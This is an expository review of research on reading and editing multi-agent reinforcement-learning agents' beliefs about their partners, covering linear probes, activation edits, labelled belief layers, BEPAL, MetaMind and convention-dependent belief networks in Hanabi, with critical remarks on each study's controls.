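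It is less clear that the network learned to compute this. Even with random weights, 128 ReLU units would give a linear probe some piecewise linear functions to combine, and the probe might partly approximate a distance with them. Probing an untrained network of the same size would be a useful second control.

A probe can also beat 33% without any information about the partner, by reading only the observing agent's own target. If the agents always divided the landmarks perfectly and the observing agent's target was landmark 1, the partner would be going to 2 or 3, and a guess between them would be right half the time. The agents often failed to divide the landmarks, so the actual figure would be lower. Still, an accuracy of 55% early in the episode is less impressive compared with 50% than with 33%, while 80% is well above both.

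### A belief that the agent may not need

None of these comparisons shows that the agent uses the information. *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* suggests that it needs only part of it. An agent heading for landmark 1 has to know whether that landmark will be free, but not which partner will take landmark 2 and which will take landmark 3. The probe is scored on that distinction, which is the paper's explanation for why accuracy never reaches 100%, even when the partner is already at its landmark. The paper also suggests that the second layer holds less information about the partners because it is closer to the choice of action. A probe trained to predict "will someone else take my landmark?" might be a better guide to what the agent does.

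The readout is also hard to treat as a belief because the researchers trained the probes on where the partner actually went. A probe's wrong answer may therefore come from an error in the agent's belief or an error in the readout, and average accuracy mixes the two. Episodes in which two agents headed for the same landmark could help separate them. If the probe on one agent showed the partner heading elsewhere until the two met, that would look like a real belief error and would also explain the agent's move. The agents covered all three landmarks in only about half of the episodes, so there are plenty of episodes to study.

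### Partners learned by heart

The probe results above come from agents trained with a modified scheme. With the standard scheme, the probes scored suspiciously well. In one training run, agent 3 went to landmark 3 in 99% of successful episodes, so a probe could do well on agent 3 by always predicting landmark 3, without using the activations. Agents 1 and 2 split the other two landmarks, each going to a different one about 75% of the time.

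These habits are an easy way to share out landmarks with familiar partners. To test them with unfamiliar partners, Matiisen and colleagues paired each trained agent with two "Sheldons", agents that always go to a fixed spot. Agent 3 and the Sheldons covered all the landmarks in 78% of episodes when the Sheldons left landmark 3 free, but in only 5% when they left landmark 1 free and 2% when they left landmark 2 free. Three trained agents together had succeeded in 48% of episodes in that run, so agent 3 did better with Sheldons than with trained partners only when landmark 3 was free.

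The researchers tried three changes to the training. The first shuffled the order of the agents in every episode. Under the standard scheme, an agent's observation lists its partners in a fixed order, so the agent could learn that the partner listed second goes to landmark 2. Shuffling removes this clue. The second change gave all three agents the same network. The third trained several networks for each position, so that every agent met more varied partners. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which the agents covered all three landmarks, averaged over five training runs.

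| Training scheme | With training partners | With Sheldons |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| Shuffled order | 43.0% | 40.4% |
| One shared network | 32.8% | 38.0% |
| Several networks per position | 60.8% | 29.5% |

Shuffling nearly closed the gap, but somewhat reduced performance with familiar partners. Training several networks per position did not help with the Sheldons, because agents trained this way still developed favourite landmarks. Collisions rose at least tenfold with Sheldons under every scheme, including shuffling. The success rates do not capture this increase, which would matter for real robots.

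Matiisen and colleagues report success rates for the games with Sheldons, not probe accuracy, but the standard agents suggest how a probe might go wrong. Suppose a Sheldon that always goes to landmark 1 replaces agent 3, and the probe on agent 1 still shows the newcomer heading for landmark 3. The readout is wrong about the newcomer, but it could still correctly report a false belief, because agent 1 may also be acting as if whoever is in agent 3's position will take landmark 3. Checking the readout against the simulator can't establish whether agent 1 holds that belief, so agent 1 itself has to be studied.

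Habits of this kind also appear outside MADDPG. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (2025) trained agents on a prediction game, some with memory and some without, and both kinds nearly reached the best possible score. Yet their actions depended very little on their observations or the contents of their memory. They had settled on simple conventions, so they did not need to work out the state of the game or what the others were doing.

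### Reading a new partner's skill

The obvious remedy is to train agents with a variety of partners. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) did this using Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and serve soup in a shared kitchen. They probed for the partner's skill instead of its goal. Each partner had separate speeds for preparing ingredients and for serving, and the trained agent could assign it either job. Ideally, the agent would find out which job the partner did faster and assign that one.

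The agent was a *recurrent* network, which carries a list of numbers (here 128) from one step to the next as memory. Its only reward was for soup. The partners' speeds in tests came from a set that only partly overlapped the one used in training. The agent still delivered more soup than an agent without memory or one that had trained with a single partner, and it was more likely to give its partner the job the partner did faster.

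At the start of an episode, linear probes on the agent's memory predicted the partner's speeds no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent watched its partner work. They did best on the agent that had trained with varied partners and could assign the jobs. When such an agent could not assign the jobs, its memory contained less information about the partner's speeds than even the memory of the agent that had trained with only one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that an agent comes to represent its partner's abilities when it can act on them.

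That seems to explain the differences between the agents, but accuracy rose over the episode for all three. A memory that records what the agent sees will contain traces of a fast partner even if the agent never uses them. The researchers also trained and tested each probe on the same set of partners, using different episodes. Even when a partner was new to the agent, the probe had been trained on it, so the results do not show how well the probe would read an agent's view of a partner new to both.

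In another test, the researchers swapped the partner halfway through each 600-step episode for one with the opposite strengths. Soup production fell and then recovered, the agent switched its partner to the other job, and its memory came to resemble that of agents who had worked with such a partner from the start. The agent's memory and decisions changed together, as expected if it acts on what it has learned about the partner. But the researchers changed the partner and not the activations, so what the agent saw could have caused both changes independently.

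### The case for opening finished networks

*Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) also tried decoding on a much larger system, a team of networks that played the video game Dota 2. Decoders trained on the networks' internal state predicted which objectives the team and its enemies would take. As the networks received more training, the decoders became more accurate and could predict objectives earlier.

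Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) report in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* that studies like this remained uncommon for groups of agents. They argue for interpreting trained networks directly instead of building networks that are easy to interpret from the start. Building them that way restricts the design, which can make agents less capable and is hard to scale to many agents. But it does have an advantage here. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) describes networks that must output human-readable concepts before choosing an action, so a researcher can edit a concept and see whether the team was relying on it. Changing the design of an existing network may not be practical, though.

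Poupart and colleagues propose several uses for direct methods. Probes could track when each agent in a group gains or loses an ability during training. Comparing what different agents respond to could expose *Clever Hans* behaviour, such as a fixed preference for landmark 3. The term comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner. They also suggest steering a team by editing activations, for instance to spread its members over different resource sites. These are still proposals, and the paper acknowledges that interpretability methods can produce illusions and that there are no correct explanations to check them against. Researchers also need better tests, including tests in situations unlike those in training.

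### Sokoban and the three corridors

The next step after decoding is to edit the activations. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* for an agent that plays alone. The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small maze. Its memory has the same layout as the eight-by-eight board, with 32 numbers per square in each of its three layers. For each square, one probe used those 32 numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Both probes were far more accurate than probes trained on the raw board.

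A probe for an outcome k has a list of weights wₖ, one for each activation. To plant a plan, the researchers added these weights to the activations g at a chosen square:

g′ = g + wₖ.

Researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the agent's memory to mark squares on the short route as "never" and point the agent towards the long route. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer, compared with 28% to 34% after edits of similar size based on random probes. Edits meant to make it push a box the long way round worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32%. So the agent acted on the plans that the probes had found, at least in these levels.

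In *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, Cao (2026) applied the same approach to two agents. They start in a shared area at the bottom of a grid nine squares wide and seven high and have to reach goals at the ends of three corridors. Each agent receives its own goal but not its partner's, and they lose points if they collide. Cao trained probes on one agent's memory to predict the other's corridor and scored them by macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each corridor, then averages over the corridors. The score rose from 0.344 at the start, about what guessing would give, to 0.903 by the fifth step.

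In one respect this is a cleaner demonstration than the landmark experiment, because the partner has a definite goal that the observing agent cannot know at first. But Cao does not report how well a probe would do if given only the raw observation. On such a small grid, a partner may be in its corridor or just outside it after five steps, so that probe might have done nearly as well. The high score shows that information about the partner reached the agent's memory, but without this control it is hard to tell whether the agent inferred anything or merely stored the partner's position.

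Then Cao added the probe's weights to the agent's memory during play, as Bush and colleagues had done. This slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next move, but not its longer-term behaviour. Only edits towards the right-hand corridor had a larger immediate effect than a random edit, by a factor of 1.35. Cao's explanation is that the rest of the network may not use the direction in the activations that best predicts the partner's corridor. Information about the partner may be spread thinly over many activations, and a destination several steps away is less directly connected to the next move than the plans in Sokoban were.

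A simpler explanation may be that the edit changed the belief but had little effect on the route, because the agent's own goal doesn't change when it learns where the partner is going. If the two goals are in different corridors, the agent should mostly carry on as before and perhaps give way at a crossing. A better test would use a situation where the agent should act differently depending on the partner's corridor, just as Bush and colleagues built levels with two routes.

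### The breakdown in Overcooked

Cao wanted to try the method on something harder. Two agents trained on ordinary Sokoban levels were unsuitable because one solved the puzzle while the other stood in a corner, so Cao used ready-made Overcooked agents instead. Their networks compress the view of the kitchen into a single list of 64 numbers before it reaches the memory, so no part of the memory corresponds to a particular square. When Cao added the weights of a probe for "dish", the team's score fell by 20 points, but Cao could not tell why because the edit did not specify where the dish was or who was holding it.

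Cao concludes from this that current methods need a memory that maps onto the squares of the board, which is probably too strong. The landmark agents and the soup-making agents of Mon-Williams and colleagues had no such map, and probes could still read a partner's destination or speed from them. Those are facts about the partner as a whole, whereas a useful belief about Cao's dish has several parts, including where it is and who holds it, which a single direction cannot specify. The failure is therefore evidence against being able to read detailed spatial beliefs from a compressed memory, but not against being able to read a partner's attributes in Overcooked.

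Cao names another weakness that affects the three-corridor result. Both agents used the same network, so the decoded intent might come from the shared weights instead of from watching the partner. But sharing weights does not reveal the partner's private goal, and the chance-level score at the start suggests that nothing else did either. A more likely problem is that an agent learns to read only partners that move just as it would. Pairing it with a separately trained partner, or with a Sheldon, would test this. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), a design for unfamiliar partners, adds a separate module trained specifically to track the partner, even when the partner is out of sight, instead of relying on what the memory happens to contain.

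### Removing what two agents share

In *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and colleagues, 2025), intervening on information about partners did change behaviour. Most of the study concerns the brains of interacting mice, but it also includes two artificial agents on a board. An explorer earns points for visiting new tiles, and a chaser earns them mainly for bumping into the explorer. Each agent sees only part of the board and has its own recurrent network with 256 units. The two networks share no weights, which avoids the problem in Cao's design.

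From a trained agent's activations, a classifier could tell whether its partner was approaching or escaping. It could not do so for agents trained without any reward for interaction. The researchers then looked for patterns of activity that rose and fell together in the two networks. They computed how strongly each unit in one network varied with each unit in the other, and extracted the pair of directions, one per network, along which the activity varied together most. They repeated this for further directions at right angles to the earlier ones. If the columns of a matrix U are the chaser's top ten directions and h is its activity, then

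h′ = h − UUᵀh

is the same activity with those ten directions removed. The chaser chose its actions from h′ instead of h. It collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a similar amount of randomly chosen activity had no significant effect.

This is better evidence than any probe accuracy that the network uses the information, and the network had no map of the board. It is harder to say what the chaser lost, because the ten directions carried information about its own behaviour as well as the explorer's, and removing either could spoil a chase. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), which studies language-model agents, points out that one altered action changes the history to which both players then respond, so researchers need to let the game run on after an edit. Zhang and colleagues did so, but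 a small initial mistake by the chaser could then grow as the explorer got away.

Replacing the information would reveal more than deleting it. If the explorer is on the chaser's right and a researcher edits the chaser's activations to represent it on the left, a chaser that acts on this belief should turn left.

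## Training a network to state its beliefs, including beliefs about beliefs

Probing a finished network works only if the network happens to have stored the belief in a form the probe can read. A designer can instead reserve a place for the belief before training. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) did this for agents that learn by trial and error, and also rewarded each agent for predicting the others' beliefs.

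### A layer with labels

An ordinary policy network turns an observation into an action through layers of unlabelled activations. In this design, one middle layer has a labelled output for each belief the designer lists. For example, one output might represent the belief that a door is locked.

A *belief network* computes these outputs, b, from the observation. During training, the simulator supplies the true values, and a loss called L_belief measures how far b is from them. The loss is the squared error for continuous quantities and the cross-entropy for discrete ones. The cross-entropy is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer, so it is 0.11 when p is 90% and 2.30 when p is 10%.

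The listed beliefs b are rarely enough to act on, since an agent that knows the door is locked still has to find its way around the walls. A second network therefore compresses the observation into unlabelled numbers z, called the *residual*. The remaining layers take b and z together as input and choose the action.

If the residual contained a copy of the beliefs, the later layers could ignore b. Oguntola and colleagues therefore penalise the *mutual information* between b and z, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent. Since it is hard to compute directly, another network, q, learns how likely each residual is given the beliefs, and the penalty is

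L_residual = mean of ln q(z | b) over matched pairs − mean of ln q(z | b) over mismatched pairs.

In a matched pair, b and z come from the same observation. If q finds residuals more likely alongside their own beliefs than alongside someone else's, the residual is carrying information about the beliefs, and training pushes that information out. The full loss is

L = α L_PPO + β L_belief + γ L_residual,

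where α, β and γ are weights, and L_PPO is the part that teaches the agent to earn reward, using a standard method called proximal policy optimisation.

The belief network learns only from the true values, not from the reward. If the reward also trained it, an agent might learn to state falsehoods that increase its reward.

### Predicting what the others believe

Each agent also predicts the belief outputs of every agent i:

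Pᵢ = b + fᵢ(x),

where b is the agent's own belief and fᵢ is a learned correction. With a correction of zero, the agent assumes that everyone believes what it does, like a child who fails the Sally-Anne test. For a single continuous belief and K agents, the extra reward is

r_tom = −(1/K) Σᵢ (Pᵢ − bᵢ)²,

where bᵢ is agent i's actual output. The agent's total reward is r_task + λ r_tom, with λ setting how much the predictions count.

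Suppose the two hospital robots, A and B, share a motorised cart. B has just seen on the cart's display that its battery is at 20%. A last saw the cart fully charged and still believes the battery is at 100%. B's network outputs a correction of +60 points for A, so B predicts that A believes the battery is at 80%. The squared error is (0.80 − 1.00)² = 0.04. B's prediction of its own belief is exact, so the average over the two robots is 0.02 and r_tom is −0.02. If B earns 1 for a delivery and λ is 0.5, its total reward is 0.99. Without the correction, B would have predicted 20% for A, with a squared error of 0.64, an r_tom of −0.32 and a total reward of 0.84.

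B does well here by coming close to A's false belief. Compared with the cart's real charge, the same prediction would be 60 points out. (The paper's own example is a locked door that A believes is unlocked, but it swaps "locked" and "unlocked" when it describes what B should believe.)

Oguntola and colleagues used the prediction error to define a reward, r_tom, rather than adding it to the loss, because they wanted it to influence where agents go as well as what they predict. An agent can raise r_tom by watching the others or learning to communicate with them, but also by steering towards situations where the others' beliefs are easy to guess, which requires less understanding. Because the reward does not train the belief networks, a team at least cannot learn to state the same belief all the time.

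Discrete beliefs may bias the reward towards situations in which the other agents are sure of something, whether or not they are right. If a partner's belief is a probability, a perfect prediction of it has a cross-entropy of ln 2, or about 0.69, when the belief is 50/50, but zero when the belief is certain. It is also unclear from the paper how the reward improves the correction fᵢ. Rewards normally make an agent's actions more or less likely, and a prediction is not an action unless the designer treats it as one.

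### A game of deception

The test was a game with two landmarks, two "good" agents and an adversary. One landmark is the target, but no agent is told which. Each good agent observes a weighted sum of the team's distances to the target, so it can work out which landmark is the target as the team moves. The adversary has to infer the target from the good agents' movements. The good agents score when one of them is close to the target and the adversary is far from it. The adversary loses points for its distance from the target. The episode ends when the adversary reaches either landmark, and it receives a bonus for the target or a penalty for the other. The printed formula reverses the bonus and the penalty. The labelled beliefs concerned which landmark is the target and how much weight each agent's distance carries.

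The table shows the average reward per episode over five training runs.

| Belief layer | Second-order reward | Good agents | Adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.89 | −15.32 |
| All agents | None | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| All agents | Good agents only | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| All agents | Adversary only | 1.64 | −14.01 |

Whichever side had the second-order reward did better, and its opponent did worse. Without the reward, each good agent drifted towards its own landmark, but with it they sometimes swapped landmarks during an episode. The adversary seemed to wander without the reward and went quickly to one of the landmarks when it had it.

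Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary, since they come from a single simple game. They report rewards but not how accurate the beliefs or second-order predictions were, so it is unclear whether the good agents won by anticipating what the adversary would think. Almost any extra reward can change how agents explore. A useful control would be to compute r_tom from beliefs recorded in a different episode. If the good agents still improved, predicting the adversary's beliefs could not be the reason.

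### How information gets round the labelled layer

The main objection to this design is that the labelled beliefs may be accurate but have no effect on the action, because the information that matters reaches the later layers through the residual. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) measured how serious this problem is in image classifiers with the same two channels, where labelled "concepts", such as a bird's feather colour, take the place of beliefs. They replaced an image's concepts with those of a randomly chosen image, recorded how often the network still classified the image correctly, and then did the same with the residual. The results below are for photographs of 200 bird species.

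| Network | Unaltered | Random concepts | Random residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 75% | 2% | – |
| Unrestricted residual | 79% | 75% | 4% |
| Residual with mutual-information penalty | 76% | 19% | 44% |

The network with an unrestricted residual was almost as accurate with another bird's concepts as with those it had predicted from the photograph, so reading its concept layer as an explanation would have been misleading. The penalty that Oguntola and colleagues use was the best remedy tested, but accuracy with random concepts was still 19%, well above the 2% of a network that uses only its concepts. The penalty did less when the concept labels were noisier, and random concepts then reduced accuracy only from 73% to 54%.

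Inserting correct concepts was a poor test of how much a network relies on its concepts. It raised the accuracy of the network with the unrestricted residual from 79% to 93%, although inserting wrong concepts hardly reduced that network's accuracy. An inspector who only corrects an agent's beliefs could therefore see an improvement and overestimate how much the agent relies on them.

*Disentangled Concept-Residual Models*, a follow-up by Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2026), reports more favourable results. Across five datasets, the penalty restored the networks' reliance on their concepts without reducing accuracy. But these are classification tasks, and the problem may be harder for agents. The good agents in the deception game work out the target from positions and distances, and they need much of the same information to move. A residual that keeps all of that information also keeps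 everything used to compute the belief, so the penalty must either remove something useful or leave the belief recoverable. The paper does not report how much mutual information remained. The penalty also depends on q, which can only detect relationships that it has learned.

The labelled layer can carry hidden information. The post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* reports that bird classifiers trained end to end put extra information into their concept layer. An output of 0.93 instead of 0.91 for "spotted wings" might help to identify the species. Oguntola and colleagues' rule that the reward never adjusts the belief network should prevent the agent from learning such a code. But the belief network then amounts to a probe installed in advance, because it outputs its best estimate of the truth from the observation even if the rest of the agent doesn't use that estimate.

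Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, propose a score for the bypass. They run a network normally and then again with the side channel cut off from the input, and count how often the prediction stays the same. Networks trained only for accuracy scored poorly, and adding a penalty for disagreement between the two runs improved their scores. They also show that a network may use its side channel even if the concepts contain everything it needs. For example, a linear layer cannot compute from two concepts whether exactly one of them is true, so it has to get that answer from the side channel.

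An agent would need a different score, because it may have good reason to use its residual to navigate. A more direct test would be to change the belief from "landmark 1 is the target" to "landmark 2 is the target", leave the residual unchanged and see where the agent goes. With the labelled layer, this is as easy as editing an entry in a MOSAIC worldview. Oguntola and colleagues do not report such a test. Their safeguard makes it more likely that the stated belief affects the action, but the bird results suggest that it may be only partly effective. Until someone runs the test, it is safest to treat the layer as showing what the network was trained to report.

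### BEPAL: a decoder that comes off after training

*Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents BEPAL (BElief-based Predictive Auxiliary Learning), a method for teams whose members send each other messages. Each agent combines its observation with the messages it receives to update a list of numbers, its hidden state. One small network uses the hidden state, not the stated belief, to choose a move, and another decides whether to broadcast the hidden state to the team.

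During training, a belief decoder also reads the hidden state and predicts facts that the agent may be unable to see, such as where its teammates are and how they are moving. The simulator supplies the true values, and the loss is

L = L_RL + λ L_aux,

where L_RL comes from the game's rewards and L_aux is the decoder's squared error. Unlike an ordinary probe, the decoder changes the network it reads, because its errors also adjust the part that computes the hidden state. Once training ends, the designers remove the decoder, so it adds no computation when the agents run. It also means that an operator who wants to see the beliefs of a working team has to put the decoder back.

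The training helped in all four kinds of game that Huang and colleagues tried. Five predators hunting a moving prey on a 12-by-12 grid caught it in 21 steps on average, compared with 39 for TarMAC, a similar system without the decoder. In a football exercise with three attackers, the success rate was 86% instead of 31%. The gains were smaller when agents passed messages along a network of links instead of broadcasting to everyone. The researchers attribute this to such agents having less up-to-date information from which to form a belief.

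In one hunt, no predator had seen the prey by step 3, and the decoder on Predator 2 wrongly placed it in an unexplored part of the map. By step 5, Predator 1 had found the prey and broadcast its own hidden state. Predator 2 still could not see the prey, but the decoded position moved towards the right place and was nearly exact by step 7, so the information had clearly reached Predator 2 through the message.

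The guess at step 3 is harder to interpret because squared error is lowest, on average, when the prediction is the mean of the possibilities. If the prey is equally likely to be in column 1 or column 11, the best output is column 6, even though the prey isn't there. An operator who took this output as the agent's belief would think the agent was confidently wrong, when its hidden state might contain both possibilities. A decoder that gave a probability for each square would avoid the problem.

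Huang and colleagues describe the decoded beliefs as models that the agents can act on. They found that teams performed better when the decoder's errors were smaller. For the predators, however, each data point was a training episode. Agents usually get better at both predicting and hunting as training goes on, so the two would be correlated even if neither helped the other. The comparison with TarMAC is stronger evidence, but it shows that training the decoder improves the hidden state, not that the agent uses each decoded fact.

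There are two reasons to doubt that the agent always uses the decoded information to choose its moves. The network that chooses the move is a single linear layer, while the decoder for positions has two layers and may extract information that the linear layer cannot. Huang and colleagues also want the hidden state to keep facts about teammates that earn no immediate reward and that ordinary training might erase, so the decoder shows what the agent was taught to retain. Given the results, some of this information must be useful, but nobody has edited the hidden state to find out which parts.

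### MetaMind: inferring others from oneself

Both designs need a simulator that supplies the true answers. *MetaMind* (Wang, Shelim and colleagues, 2026) uses no labelled beliefs. Each agent first trains alone, learning to encode its observations and goal as a list of numbers, which the paper calls a belief, and to plan with it. It then learns to work backwards from its own actions. One network infers its goal from its actions, and another infers its belief from an action and the inferred goal. Because the actions are its own, the agent can check these inferences against its actual goal and belief. The inferred goal and belief must also lead its policy to choose the original action again.

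In a team, the agent applies the same two networks to the actions of others. If it would turn left only when it believed an enemy was on the left, it attributes that belief to a teammate that turns left. In principle, this inference can recover a false belief, because it depends on what the teammate did, not on where the enemy is. The agent uses the inferred goals and beliefs to predict what the others will do and to plan its own moves.

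But the same action can have several explanations. A teammate might turn left to attack an enemy on the left or to flee from one on the right. Wang and colleagues prove a condition under which the agent identifies the right goal. The agent compares the teammate's actions with those it would have predicted under each candidate goal. Suppose the total error for the true goal is at most δ, and the errors for any other goal differ from those for the true goal by at least γ. By the triangle inequality, the total error for a wrong goal is at least γ − δ. If δ is less than γ/2, this is greater than δ, so the true goal fits best. For example, if γ is 10 and δ is 4, the true goal has an error of at most 4 and every other goal has an error of at least 6.

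The proof covers goals but not beliefs. The theorem assumes that the belief the agent infers is close to the one its teammate holds, because δ includes the distance between them. The value of δ is also larger for teammates that act differently from the agent in the same situation. MetaMind is therefore most reliable with teammates that resemble the agent, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail with adversaries or unfamiliar goals.

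The researchers tested MetaMind on battles in the video game StarCraft, where it won more often than the other systems on most maps. On one hard map, it won 80% of battles, compared with 72% for the next best system, MARIE. When they replaced one member of a trained team with an agent from another training run, MetaMind's median win rate after a little further training was 63%, and MARIE's was 26%. This suggests that MetaMind adapts better to new partners. But nine of the 12 maps for which the paper lists goals have only one category of goal, so success on those maps is little evidence that the agent can tell goals apart.

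The agent uses the inferred beliefs when it plans, but they reflect how the observer would explain an action if it had taken that action itself, which may not be what the other agent believes. Wang and colleagues do not compare the inferred beliefs with the other agent's own. An operator could not simply read an inferred belief, since it consists of 128 unlabelled numbers. Comparing these numbers directly with the teammate's own might not work either, because two separately trained networks can encode the same belief differently. A researcher could instead train a probe on each agent to predict the same fact, such as where that agent thinks the nearest enemy is, and then apply the observer's probe to the belief the observer infers for its teammate.

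## Hanabi: when a belief depends on the partner's conventions

An agent trained with MetaMind interprets a teammate's action as if it had taken the action itself. This interpretation is wrong when the two players use the same action to mean different things. That often happens in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players build one stack per colour, from 1 up to 5, and score a point for each card stacked, so a perfect score is 25. With two players, each holds five cards facing outwards. On their turn, players can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, a player names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. Discarding a card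 recovers a token. If a player plays a card that fits on no stack, the team loses one of its three lives, and a team that loses all three scores nothing.

There are too few tokens to describe every card, so players use *conventions*, shared rules that give a hint more than its literal meaning. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from H-Group, a set of conventions that human players use. The red, green and blue stacks have reached 3, yellow has reached 4 and purple 2. Alice tells Bob that one of his cards is a 4. If the only other 4 he can see is the yellow one on the table, nine remain, and six of them (two each of red, green and blue) would fit on a stack. Based on the rules alone, the card has a 67% chance of being playable. Under the H-Group convention, this hint means that Bob should play the card, so it must be a red, green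 or blue 4.

### What a hint is worth

Bob's certainty depends on his being right about Alice's convention. Suppose a player thinks a card has a 0.3 chance of being playable, and the partner hints at playable cards with probability 0.9 and at other cards with probability 0.1. After a hint, Bayes' rule gives

P(playable | hint) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34 ≈ 0.79.

If the partner's hints don't depend on whether the card is playable, the two hint probabilities are equal and cancel out, so the chance that it is playable stays at 0.3. Under the first convention, if the partner could have hinted at the card but did not, the chance falls to 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.63), or about 0.05.

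*Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (Muglich, Zintgraf et al., 2022) gives the general rule for updating a belief after a partner acts. For each possible situation, the player multiplies its old belief by the probability that the partner would have taken that action in that situation and by the probability of what the player then observed, and rescales the results to add up to one. A player cannot do this calculation without knowing how the partner chooses its actions.

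Suppose a player assumes the first convention, but the partner's hints ignore playability. The player will be 79% confident in cards that are unplayable 70% of the time. With the hospital robots, an inspector could work out from the message log alone that A should have put B's battery at about 60%. In Hanabi, a single log supports 79% confidence under the first convention and 30% if hints ignore playability. Before blaming the error on the player's reasoning, an inspector has to decide which convention the player had good reason to expect.

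### A separate network for the belief

Two-player Hanabi has about 6 × 10¹³ starting positions, too many for an exact calculation over every possibility. Researchers therefore train a second network, separate from the one that plays, to estimate the hidden hand. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, uses a standard version. Write h₁, …, hₙ for the cards in a player's hand and τ for the player's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far. The belief network B predicts the hand one card at a time:

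p(h₁, …, hₙ | τ) = B(h₁ | τ) × B(h₂ | τ, h₁) × … × B(hₙ | τ, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁).

Each prediction takes the earlier cards into account because the cards constrain one another. There is only one red 5, for example, so if the first card is the red 5, the second cannot be. The simulator knows the true hand, and training minimises the cross-entropy, added up over the cards:

L = −Σₖ ln B(hₖ | τ, h₁, …, hₖ₋₁),

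where h₁, …, hₙ are now the true cards.

The belief network bases its estimates on the game history and the conventions in the games it was trained on. It does not read the playing network's activations, so it is not a probe, and the playing network may represent something else. If the playing network has never learned to use a certain kind of hint, the belief network will still output 79% for a card after such a hint, even though the playing network treats the card no differently from before. An inspector who wanted to know the playing network's belief would also need to probe that network or check whether it plays the card.

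### Good players who fail together

Researchers measure the effect of conventions by comparing two scores. In *self-play*, an agent plays with a copy of itself or the partner it trained with. In *cross-play*, it plays with an agent from a separate training run. Mirakhor recorded about 200,000 games at each of two skill levels, using 12 training runs per level that differed only in their random starting point.

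| Players | Self-play score | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 17.92 | 3.20 |
| Expert | 22.96 | 1.78 |

The experts play very well with familiar partners but very badly with each other. Their cross-play score is even lower than the medium players', but the margins of error (0.87 for medium and 1.20 for expert) are too wide to conclude that skill makes the problem worse. An agent trained on such recordings tends to pick up whichever convention is most common in them, which Mirakhor calls *convention lock-in*.

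Mirakhor's remedy, BEACON, sorts the recorded games by style of play, then trains a specialist player and a belief network on each group. In one analysis, the medium-level games fell into four groups. The specialists scored 17 to 19 points with copies of themselves and less than 3 with one another, so the groups seemed to capture different conventions. Another agent then learns to play with all of them. At some points in its practice games, the program picks a specialist at random, draws a plausible hidden hand from that specialist's belief network, and simulates the next few moves with the specialist as partner. The agent learns from this how the game might have gone with a partner who used another convention.

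With the expert recordings, BEACON agents from different runs averaged 24.18 together. They averaged 13.47 with agents trained by other methods, so they still played poorly with unfamiliar partners. Off-Belief Learning, which trains an agent to interpret past moves as if a fixed reference player had made them, did far worse, at 4.44. Without the simulated continuations, BEACON's 13.47 fell to 11.21, a difference within the margins of error. The continuations more clearly sped up training, which took about 3 billion game steps instead of 10 billion, although this count seems to leave out the simulated steps.

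Thirty people also played with the agents. They averaged 17.48 points with BEACON, 17.02 with Off-Belief Learning and 2.14 with SAD (Simplified Action Decoder), a method that does not restrict conventions. None of them knew Hanabi beforehand, so they brought few conventions of their own, and experienced players might have been harder partners. Mirakhor reports all these scores but not how accurately the belief networks predicted the hidden hands. (AmongUs-X, the other project in the thesis, does measure beliefs, by asking language-model agents whom they suspect.)

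### Understanding an unfamiliar convention

Muglich and colleagues asked whether a belief network could interpret the moves of a player whose games were not in its training data. They describe one player that hints "green" to mean that the partner's rightmost card is playable, and another that hints "yellow" to mean the same thing. Either convention works well when both players use it, but these two players would misunderstand each other.

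Muglich and colleagues used 13 players trained with SAD and 12 trained with *Other-Play*, a method that randomly relabels the colours during training so that players cannot come to rely on a rule like "green means rightmost". The SAD players averaged 23.97 in self-play but only 6.26 in cross-play, while the Other-Play players averaged 23.1 and 16.88. The researchers trained belief networks on the games of one, six or 12 players and tested them on a player whose games had been left out of the training. For comparison, they also trained a network on that player's own games and calculated a *grounded belief*, which uses only what the rules imply.

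The networks trained on several players predicted the hidden cards almost as well as the one trained on the test player. They may have learned to recognise a new convention from the game so far, or the new player's convention may have resembled one in the training set. Muglich and colleagues found some support for the second explanation, since predictions tended to be better for players who scored well with at least one of the training players.

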